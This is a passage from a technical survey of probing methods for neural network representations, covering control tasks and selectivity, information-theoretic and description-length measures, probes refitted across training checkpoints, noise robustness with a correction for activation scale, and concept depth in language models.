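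The argument is about whether a boundary can separate the examples. It doesn't cover how long an optimiser takes to find that boundary, so a briefly trained probe may fall short of 100% accuracy even when perfect separation is possible. Perfect separation is impossible if two examples have identical activations but different labels.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on held-out examples reveals when a probe has memorised individual training examples, but not when it has memorised a tag for each word, because most of the same words appear in the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can memorise tags in this way.

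Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with a word-embedding layer followed by two layers that take context into account. One task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. They built the control task by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags. A word kept its random tag in every sentence.

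A probe can do well on these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. Its highest expected score is the share of evaluation words that also occur in training, plus correct guesses on the rest. The random labels in the PatchTST check could not measure this ability because they were drawn separately for each example.

The other task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Its control randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

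The table gives tagging results for ELMo's first contextual layer in per cent. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score, in percentage points. The default nonlinear probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and the restricted ones had 10. The restricted linear probe had a weight matrix of rank 10, so it could use only 10 directions of activation space.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
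|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, restricted | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The default linear and nonlinear probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear ones are far better at learning arbitrary control tags. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the control tags right, because it only had to learn one tag per word and common words make up much of any text. It could not have fitted a separate random tag for each token, since it had only 1,024 coordinates and about 950,000 training tokens.

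Nonlinear probes had a clearer advantage in finding grammatical dependencies. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, reached 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, but scored slightly higher on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about sentence structure may be available only to nonlinear probes, which can justify using one despite its capacity to memorise.

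### Which restrictions reduced memorising

Shrinking the hidden layers worked well for tagging, as the table shows. Training on fewer sentences also worked, since the probe needs fewer examples to learn general rules about tags than to memorise every word. On the dependency task, however, training on fewer sentences greatly reduced real accuracy. Weight decay helped on that task if Hewitt and Liang chose its strength well. A value of 0.1 raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%.

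Dropout, then the most popular regularization method, did not reliably help nonlinear probes. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the tagging selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. It helped the simpler probes, raising the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7.

Hewitt and Liang tried early stopping with limits from 50,000 steps down to 1,500 and found little effect on selectivity in tagging, though it improved the nonlinear probes on the dependency task. Closing the gap between training and validation accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily stop a probe from memorising words, because the memorised tags raise both accuracies.

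### When selectivity reverses the order of layers

The linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% from its second. Selectivity was lower for the first layer, at 26.0, than for the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings, and use the word's identity as a shortcut to the tag.

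Results from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings support this explanation. A linear probe on this network reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing useful about tags.

But the reversal comes almost entirely from the control task. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on control tags. The second layer may therefore be more selective because it has lost information about which word it is processing, not because it represents parts of speech better. The pattern is also less uniform than Hewitt and Liang's summary suggests, since the bilinear dependency probe was slightly less selective on the second layer (6.2) than on the first (6.7).

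*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that success on a control task may not come from the probe alone. The tags are random, but the activations contain the word identities needed to look them up. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task for tagging, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite.

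### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the activations $R$ and the label $Y$. For any probe $q$,

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid R),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, $H(Y\mid R)$ is what remains afterwards, and $H_q(Y\mid R)$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy on new data. The difference between the two sides is the average divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. A better probe makes the difference smaller, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no distinction between a probe that finds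 linguistic structure and one that learns the task.

They also propose a baseline that keeps the labels but replaces each activation vector with one that depends only on the word, to measure how much information the context added. For part-of-speech tags, the language model BERT gave a higher estimate than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, its estimate was higher in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

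Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, if every sentence produces distinct activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the original sentence. Mutual information therefore can't show what the network has achieved, and they call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. A linear probe provides one such definition by counting only the information a linear function can extract. Someone who wants to know whether a linear layer could use the information has a good reason to keep that limit, even if a nonlinear probe scores higher.

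Both approaches need a well-trained probe. In the inequality, undertraining and overconfidence each raise the held-out cross-entropy, which makes the estimate of the information too low. Stańczak and colleagues report an extreme case in multilingual BERT, where a probe that modelled each class's activations as a bell-shaped distribution tended to be more accurate than their own probes. But with all 768 coordinates, its estimate of the mutual information, as a fraction of $H(Y)$, averaged −1,067, compared with 0.78 for a linear probe. True mutual information can't be negative, so the probe's probabilities must have been badly wrong. The cause was a poor model of the activations, not training for too long.

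### How quickly a probe learns from data

Ease of extraction can also mean how few examples a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ classes and the examples divided into blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_S$, the total is

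$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_s}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j\mid h_j)}.$$

Here $|B_1|$ is the number of examples in the first block, and $q_{s-1}(y_j\mid h_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks assigns to the correct label $y_j$ of an example with activations $h_j$. The blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the dataset and so on, with the endpoint roughly doubling each time until the blocks cover all of it.

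Suppose there are 100 labels from two equally likely classes, and the first 10 take one bit each to encode. On one layer, the probe trained on those 10 already gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, so the other 90 take 0.152 bits each and the total is about 24 bits. On another layer, the probe gives both classes equal probability until it has 50 examples, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. The total is about 58 bits, although the final probes are equally good.

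Voita and Titov applied the code to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using the default probe with two hidden layers. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5.1 million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
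| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needed more examples to learn the random tags, so encoding them took 1.7 times as many bits. Eight of ten probe designs were more accurate on the random tags at this layer, but all ten needed more bits to encode them.

Code length also ranked the two contextual layers more consistently than accuracy did. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48% on the first layer and 97.31% on the second, but with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The first layer had the shorter code with all five seeds. This ranking agrees with the one by linear-probe accuracy and disagrees with the one by selectivity.

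Code length still depends on dataset size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show why in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, using a loss-data curve, which plots a probe's validation loss against its number of training examples. Validation loss is the height of this curve at one dataset size, and online code length is approximately the area under it up to that size. If two layers' curves cross, either measure can rank the layers differently as the dataset grows.

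The ranking of ELMo's three layers by code length changed with the number of examples. The embedding layer had the shortest code with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838, when the first contextual layer had the shortest. Whitney and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a target loss and measuring how many examples a probe needs to reach it. For a loss of 0.1, the first contextual layer needed 237,967 examples and the second needed all 474,838. The embedding layer never reached the target, so we know only that it needs more data. The result still depends on the choice of target, the probe and how the probe is trained.

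### Fewer examples or fewer steps

Data efficiency is separate from how many steps a probe takes to train. A training curve tracks one probe over more steps on the same examples, while a loss-data curve shows the final losses of probes trained on different numbers of examples. For example, shrinking a layer's activations slows gradient descent, but if the loss has a finite minimum and no penalty, a fully trained probe makes the same predictions as before and needs no extra examples.

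Training for a fixed number of epochs confounds dataset size with the number of updates, because a smaller dataset gets fewer updates. A high loss on a small dataset may therefore come from too few steps instead of too little data. When training stops also matters for small blocks. Voita and Titov's first block has about 950 tokens, fewer than the 1,024 coordinates in each activation vector. A probe may separate these tokens perfectly, and further training then changes its confidence on the next block.

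### Convergence, memorising and controls in 2026

A finite loss is a very weak test of convergence. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used probes to test whether the activations of six language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, contained the answers to simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. The probes were nonlinear, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The paper counts all 1,272 as converged because none had an infinite or undefined loss. Final training losses ranged from 0.001 to 3.880, and the highest corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 2%. Each probe trained for 30 epochs with all its examples in one batch, so it received only 30 updates.

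Other probes in the same study overfitted. Nadaf scored each probe by how often the correct answer was among its ten most likely tokens. Of the 591 probes that scored at least 95% on their training data, 426 scored below 10% on the test data. This is unsurprising given Cover's argument. Each task had 60 to 95 inputs, written in eight templates, which gives about 380 to 610 training examples. The activations had 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates, so even a linear probe could have fitted any labels.

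Nadaf paired each probe with a control trained on shuffled answers. The real probes scored 82% to 88% at naming an object's colour, and the controls scored 88% to 99%. There are only about eight colours, so a probe can put nearly all of them in its top ten without using the activations. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted this as a success on all six models. The best probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 94% at naming the category something belongs to, while its control scored 17%.

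This control measures less than Hewitt and Liang's. Nadaf kept all eight versions of an input on the same side of the split, so the test inputs never occur in training and the probe cannot memorise their shuffled answers. The control can therefore detect guessing from answer frequencies but not the capacity to memorise; the test split itself revealed the memorising.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard baseline for probe accuracy. A useful control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into the model. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting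 position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Selectivity against the shuffled control, measured in AUROC, was positive for all 50 probes on the main layers and averaged 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models.

### Related examples and the choice of layer

Splitting by input, as Nadaf did, stops a probe from recognising a test example from near-copies in the training set. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, apply the same rule to search results. Their probes predict whether a document answers a query, and all the documents for a query go into the same training, validation or test set. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, separate the data further. They train truth probes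 on factual statements unrelated to the entities they ask about later, so the probes also have to work on a new kind of data.

When each input has its own answer, a grouped split can leave most of the test answers out of the training labels. This probably happened with Nadaf's probes, which scored zero on plurals in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, although the model's own output layer, applied to intermediate activations, ranked the correct token in the top ten for 90% of inputs. The zero score is therefore weak evidence about whether the activations contain the answers.

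Choosing a layer also requires data that is not used for the final score. Bernardelle and colleagues choose both the layer and the penalty strength on validation queries, then test the chosen probe once. They also report the layer that scored best on the test queries. They measure agreement with human judges using Cohen's kappa, weighted for graded labels, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across six models and three versions of the labels, choosing the layer on test data raised kappa by 0.013 on average and by at most 0.037. Choosing it that way did not change whether the probe or the model's own written judgement agreed better with the human judges in any of the 18 comparisons.

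The bias matters more when a conclusion depends on a small margin. Nadaf used no validation set and reported the layer that scored best on the test inputs, out of 16 or 21. To count as a success, a probe had to score at least 10% and beat its control by at least 5 percentage points. No task had more than 19 test inputs, so getting one more input right in all eight templates was enough to meet the 5-point margin.

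## Probes fitted throughout a network's own training

Most of the probes described so far were fitted to fully trained networks. Fitting new probes to each checkpoint can show when a network learns a distinction. This work often draws on an older finding that shallow layers in image classifiers settle before deep ones.

### The claim that shallow layers settle first

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer of two image classifiers with the same layer at the end of training. They ran the same images through both versions of a layer and recorded each neuron's outputs as a list with one number per image. From each version they kept enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. They then looked for a weighted sum of one version's directions and a weighted sum of the other's that rise and fall together as closely as possible, then for a second such pair, and so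 on. The score is the average correlation $\rho_i$ over the $k$ pairs:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i.$$

A score of 1 means that, apart from the discarded directions, a linear map turns one version into the other.

On CIFAR-10, layers near the input generally approached their final state before layers further up, with an exception at the very top. Raghu and colleagues used this pattern to save computation with Freeze Training, which stops updating each layer's weights after a share of training equal to the layer's relative position in the network. Layer 3 of 10, for example, would stop after 30% of training. This method also seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

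The evidence from language models is weaker. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) cites a replication on Pythia, a family of open language models, but its own measure gave a less regular result. In models with 70 to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers stabilized, both in the last third of training.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes the order to flatter minima in the shallow layers, which make their gradients steadier. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) points out that published explanations conflict. A shallow layer may stop changing because it has reached a good state, or because the gradients reaching it have become too small to change it.

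### Two image networks over 4,000 epochs

Sharon and Dar followed training for much longer in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for 4,000 epochs, long after each network had fitted its training images perfectly. They compared each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs, instead of only with its final state.

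Their first measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts from the similarities between every pair of images. If $K$ and $L$ are the centred tables of these similarities at two epochs, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert},$$

where $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern.

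In the vision transformer, most blocks changed at the same two points in training, first when the network began to memorise unusual images and again when it fitted the whole training set. The ResNet's layers changed at different times from one another, and only some changed at those two points. Sharon and Dar located the first point by eye, so its exact timing is uncertain, but the contrast between the two architectures doesn't depend on it.

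For the second measure, Sharon and Dar trained a separate linear probe for each layer and epoch, then had the probes classify 1.25 million artificial images, each a blend of three training images. The score for two epochs is the share of these images on which their probes agree.

In the ResNet's first layer, CKA stayed high throughout, which would suggest that the layer barely changed, but the agreement between probes varied much more. Some of that disagreement may come from randomness in the probes' own training.

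Both measures also showed the ResNet's first layer moving back towards its random starting state when Adam trained the network. Once the network fitted its training data, this layer was more similar to its starting state than to its state at the epochs with the best test accuracy. A shallow layer can therefore look settled and change later. According to the probes, the return was temporary. It did not occur in the vision transformer or under plain gradient descent, and it disappeared when Sharon and Dar raised Adam's constant $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 0.01, which mostly switches off the rescaling of gradients.

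### Why a settled layer can still be slow to probe

The pixels of an image don't change during host training, so by either measure the input "layer" has converged before the first step. A probe on raw pixels can still take many steps to converge, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which makes the loss very flat in some directions. How fast a probe converges depends on the distribution of the activations at the checkpoint where it is fitted, regardless of how they changed earlier in training.

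Both similarity measures also ignore overall scale. If every activation in a layer grew tenfold, its CKA and SVCCA scores would not change, but gradient descent on a probe would behave as if the learning rate had risen a hundredfold. Conversely, a deep layer may change a lot between checkpoints but still separate the classes so widely at each one that a probe learns them in a few steps.

An old probe can fail even on a settled layer, because the activations can rotate while the SVCCA score stays at 1, leaving the probe's weights pointing in the wrong direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured this effect while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on coding tasks. The accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the old probe's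 drop came from the mismatch between its weights and the new activations.

### Four distinctions in OLMo-2 1B

Reblitz-Richardson refitted probes at every layer of OLMo-2 1B for 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from the randomly initialized network to step 36,000, by which point the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens. Alain and Bengio probed Inception v3 at only four points in its training.

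Each probe takes the average of a layer's activations over all the tokens in a sentence and predicts which side of a pair the sentence comes from. There are four sets of about 200 pairs. In the moral set, changing one word makes an action wrong, such as replacing "greeted" with "betrayed". The sentiment set swaps adjectives such as "excellent" and "terrible", and the syntax set contrasts correct sentences with scrambled or ungrammatical ones.

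The fourth set tests compositional moral meaning, where the verdict depends on how a mild word combines with the rest of the sentence. In one pair, one sentence is "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", and the other replaces "protect" with "humiliate". Reblitz-Richardson excluded strongly charged words such as "murder" and "stole" from this set.

Every probe trained for 50 epochs with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, without early stopping or a weight penalty. The compositional probes had 320 training sentences and 2,048 coordinates, so their training data are almost certainly separable, and the epoch limit determines where these probes stop.

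The onset in the table is the first checkpoint at which mean accuracy across the 16 layers reaches 70%. The bag-of-words column gives the accuracy of a classifier based only on which words a sentence contains.

| Distinction | Bag-of-words accuracy | Onset (host step) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moral word | 86% | 1,000 | 96.0% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 97.6% |
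| Compositional moral meaning | 63% | 5,000 | 76.9% |
| Syntax | 59% | 6,000 | 77.4% |

The first two distinctions clearly come before the last two, but the order of those last two is uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson ran the compositional test with four random splits of the data, which gave onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. The onset from the single syntax run falls within that range.

The other three curves also come from one split each, with no fixed starting weights for the probes. At step 1,000, the moral probe scored 76.0% in one of the study's analyses and 73.1% in another, which gives some indication of the noise. Separate probes for six kinds of moral offence were each tested on only 16 sentences, so a 12.5-point gap between two of them amounted to a difference of two sentences, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat their order as real.

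The study describes the moral and sentiment curves as jumping from chance to their plateau within one 1,000-step interval, and the other two as rising gradually. The moral curve doesn't quite fit this description, because most of its rise came after step 1,000. Its average accuracy was 58.6% in the random network, 73.1% at step 1,000 and 94.2% at step 4,000.

### Detecting words and combining them

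The onsets come in the same order as the bag-of-words scores. The more a distinction depends on individual words, the earlier the probes detect it and the higher their final scores. An early onset for the moral set therefore mainly shows that the network has learned to tell morally loaded words from neutral ones. A random network already keeps some of this information, because its embeddings give each word its own vector.

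Even the compositional pairs differ in a word or two, so the bag-of-words classifier exceeds chance on them. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added a harder test. The pairs fall into four constructions, which vary the motive for an action, its target, its consequence, or the roles of the people involved. A probe is trained on three constructions and then tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of the swapped words with the other three.

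On the finished model, after about 2.2 trillion tokens, the probes averaged 84.8% on the unseen construction, compared with 59.8% for the bag-of-words classifier. The construction about roles, with pairs such as a judge accepting a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner, was the hardest to classify from words alone. The bag-of-words classifier scored 57% on it, while the probe scored 81% without having seen it in training.

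This rules out a probe that only remembers which words go with which label, but a probe could still transfer by reading the tone of the swapped word, without combining it with the action. A bag-of-words classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated symbols, whereas a language model gives words of similar tone similar vectors. Tone is misleading in some pairs. In one, giving bread to a "hungry" stranger is the moral version and giving it to a "wealthy" one is not, although "wealthy" is the more pleasant word. A baseline like Pimentel and colleagues', which replaces each activation with a vector for the word alone, would show how much of the 84.8% comes from tone.

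Transfer accuracy also gives an earlier onset than the table. It rose from 55% in the random network to 66.7% at step 2,000, passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. The table's onset is later because it averages in-distribution accuracy over all 16 layers, which delays the measured onset of anything that only some layers represent well.

It is unclear why the compositional and syntax probes both stop near 77%. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that either the model represents both distinctions imperfectly or the probing method has a ceiling, since averaging over tokens discards word order. Testing larger models would help distinguish these explanations. Using more sentence pairs would also help, because 320 training sentences may be too few to find the best boundary in 2,048 dimensions.

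### Saturation and critical noise

After step 4,000, the moral probes' average accuracy saturated at about 94% to 96%. So for about 90% of the recorded training, examples could move closer to or further from the decision boundary with almost no effect on the accuracy curve.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise a trained probe tolerates. For layer $\ell$, with probe $f_\ell$ and activations $h_\ell$, the critical noise is

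$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma\in S : A(f_\ell,\,h_\ell+\varepsilon)<0.6\},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $A$ is the test accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ adds independent noise of size $\sigma$ to every coordinate. The set $S$ contains seven noise levels from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the one before. A layer that stays above 60% at every level gets the maximum score. A probe that starts below 60% automatically gets 0.1, so the earliest scores partly repeat the accuracy curve.

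For a linear probe, this mostly measures distance from the boundary. Noise moves an example towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. An example that starts at distance $m$ on the correct side stays on that side with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the test examples started at distance $m$ on the correct side, accuracy would fall to 60% when $\sigma$ was about $4m$.

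The distance grows if each useful coordinate separates the classes more widely or if more coordinates separate them. With $k$ coordinates that each contribute a gap of $\delta$, the distance is $\delta\sqrt k$. A wide gap in a few coordinates can therefore give the same critical noise as a narrow gap in many.

The table shows the moral probes' results, with noise values averaged over ten draws.

| Host step | Mean accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
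|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 9.12 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 18.31 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 18.44 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 10.56 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 4.69 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Taken at face value, the new measure showed two patterns that accuracy had not. Late layers tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones. After step 10,000, the network's moral distinctions became steadily more fragile, with critical noise falling by three quarters while accuracy stayed flat.

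### The correction for activation scale

Doubling a layer's activations doubles its distances $m$ and its critical noise, even though the classes are no better separated relative to the activations' size. In OLMo-2 1B, the RMS of the activations rises from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones, and 1.66 in the last layer. Noise of size 1 is therefore nearly eight times as large as a typical early activation but about the same size as a typical late one.

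The residual stream grows partly because each layer adds to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that each add an independent vector of length 1. The expected squared length of the total after $L$ layers is $L$, so its length grows roughly as $\sqrt L$. By this rule, the stream after 16 equal blocks would be four times as large as after the first. The measured growth is about twice that. The paper suggests this is because a later layer has to produce a large output to have much effect on a total that is already large.

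How much the residual stream's scale grows across layers depends on the model's design. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far, which should keep its scale about constant. Critical noise and probes trained with a shared learning rate would both be easier to compare between the layers of such a model.

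To correct for scale in OLMo-2, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to an RMS of 1 at every checkpoint, retrained the probes and added the noise again. Most of the difference between layers disappeared. Late layers tolerated 1.8 to 3.1 times as much noise as early ones, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints the critical noise no longer rose steadily from early to middle to late layers. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the remaining factor of about two is real, because rescaling leaves the correlations between coordinates in place, so equal noise in every direction can still affect two layers differently.

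The decline over training also disappeared on the corrected scale. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the corrected average rose from 13.8 to 15.0, whereas the raw average fell from 18.3 to 4.7. The compositional probes followed the same pattern, falling from 6.6 to 1.8 on the raw scale and rising from 4.1 to 5.9 on the corrected one. The most likely explanation for the raw decline is that the activations shrank as the host network trained. If so, ordinary probing would be affected too, because a fixed recipe would train probes more slowly on later checkpoints.

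Reblitz-Richardson treats rescaling the activations as equivalent to rescaling the noise. The two are exactly equivalent only if the retrained probe finds the same boundary. After 50 epochs, the two probes may have stopped at different points, so part of the change could come from their training instead of the noise.

One difference remained after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the step 1,000 checkpoint a little further, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's writing. Accuracy at the best layer was 74% or 75% in all three. The copy trained on repeated statements tolerated the least noise. Adjusting for its smaller activations removed about two thirds of the gap, but it still tolerated the least. The corrected difference from the copy trained on stories was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to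 0.91. This is weak evidence, especially with only one training run per text collection.

### Saturation in a code model

Accuracy saturated even sooner in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, trained probes to recognise 164 elements of Python. The probe for "for" had to decide whether the word begins a loop or appears somewhere else, such as in a comment or a string, so it could not rely on the word alone.

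Median probe accuracy rose from 65.3% in the untrained network to 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint, after 1,000 steps and about 4 billion tokens. It was 99.9% after 2 trillion tokens. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%. Median AUROC was already 1.000 at the first checkpoint, so it couldn't show any later improvement. Probe accuracy can therefore saturate as quickly for a distinction that depends on context as for one that depends on single words, if the context makes the distinction easy enough.

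The network itself was still changing around 84 billion tokens into training. Wilam also measured directly how strongly each neuron responds to an element of Python, and repeated the measurement with a second set of prompts to estimate chance variation. Early on, 1,000 steps of host training changed the pattern of responses by a median of 8.6 times the chance variation. Around 84 billion tokens, the same number of steps changed it by 3.6 times the chance variation.

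The typical distance from the probes' boundary also changed, from 3.2 in the untrained network to 13.8 at the first checkpoint, 16.5 at 84 billion tokens and 14.8 at the end. Results from OLMo-2 are a reason to be careful with these numbers, since a distance can change with activation scale. Wilam found that the raw size of the neurons' responses fell over training for 148 of 169 elements. When each neuron's response was divided by its ordinary spread, the size rose for 144 of them, because the spread was also shrinking.

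### A label that takes most of training to learn

For some labels, probe accuracy can rise throughout training. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models a list of six pairs, such as names with tasks, followed by distracting words and a question about one of the names. The pairs changed on every trial, so the model had to use the list. They used a probe on the middle layer to predict the right task, for which random guessing among the six gives 16.7% accuracy.

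Probe accuracy rose as the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters trained, ending between 65% and 71%. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it showed no clear trend and stayed close to the guessing rate. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a label was easy from the start or that the network never learned it, and only the level of accuracy distinguishes the two cases.

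A second implementation, with its own code and a layer chosen on separate data, probed the 1.4-billion-parameter model at every public checkpoint. Probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, which is much higher than the first implementation's result for the same model. The accuracy of the model's own answers reached only 61.0%. At the last checkpoint, the probe identified the correct task on 95.3% of the trials that the model got wrong.

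The gap between probe and model grew by about 18 points for each tenfold increase in training. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no evidence that the probe started to improve before the model did, but their test was limited because the probe already did better than chance at the first checkpoint.

A probe can be right on every one of the model's mistakes even when no information about the answer is lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose the right answer $Z$ is 0 or 1, and the model gives the first option a score of 0 and the second a score of $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks the first option. But that score is $-2$ when $Z$ is 0 and $-1$ when $Z$ is 1, so the output scores still contain the answer.

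They then trained one classifier on the final layer's activations and another on the model's scores for the possible answers, and tested both on trials with new wording. On the 193 trials the last checkpoint got wrong, the score classifier's loss was only 0.007 lower than the activation classifier's (95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher). Both classifiers did poorly, with 14.0% accuracy for the activations and 18.1% for the scores, compared with 4% for guessing among all 25 possible answers. With only 20 training examples per answer, the classifiers may have been too weak to detect a real difference.

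## Where accuracy peaks in language models

When Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers for the labels the classifiers were trained on, probe accuracy rose almost all the way to the output. Accuracy for other labels can peak at any layer, and in language models it often peaks before the final layer.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports both patterns in the same image classifiers, copies of ResNet-18 trained on a tenth of ImageNet. Probes for whether an image shows a snake, a category that covers 17 of the 1,000 training classes, became steadily more accurate with depth. Probes for whether an image has a border between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background, were most accurate in the middle layers. No training class matches this "high-low frequency" pattern, and Konz and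 colleagues suggest that later layers merge it into concepts closer to the classes.

The middle peak is the less certain result. The pattern had only 20 validation images, so each one accounts for five percentage points of accuracy. Konz and colleagues also chose the images by how strongly they activated certain neurons in an intermediate layer of another classifier, which may have favoured intermediate layers.

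### Concept depth

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so it is less obvious which labels should become easier to read with depth. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that simple concepts become readable in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They tested nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. At each layer, they fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

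Each of the nine datasets has a binary label. Cities, CommonClaim and Counterfact contain true and false statements. STSA and IMDb contain positive and negative film reviews, Sarcasm contains headlines, and HateEval contains tweets that may be hateful. StrategyQA contains questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer, and Coinflip contains questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people in turn either flip it or leave it alone.

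Jin and colleagues mark two places on each layer curve. If $\alpha_i$ is the accuracy at layer $i$ of $d$, the jumping point and the converging point are

$$J = \min\left\{\tfrac{i}{d} : \tfrac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{i-1}} \ge 1.1\right\}, \qquad C = \max\left\{\tfrac{i}{d} : \left|\tfrac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{i-1}} - 1\right| < 0.03\right\}.$$

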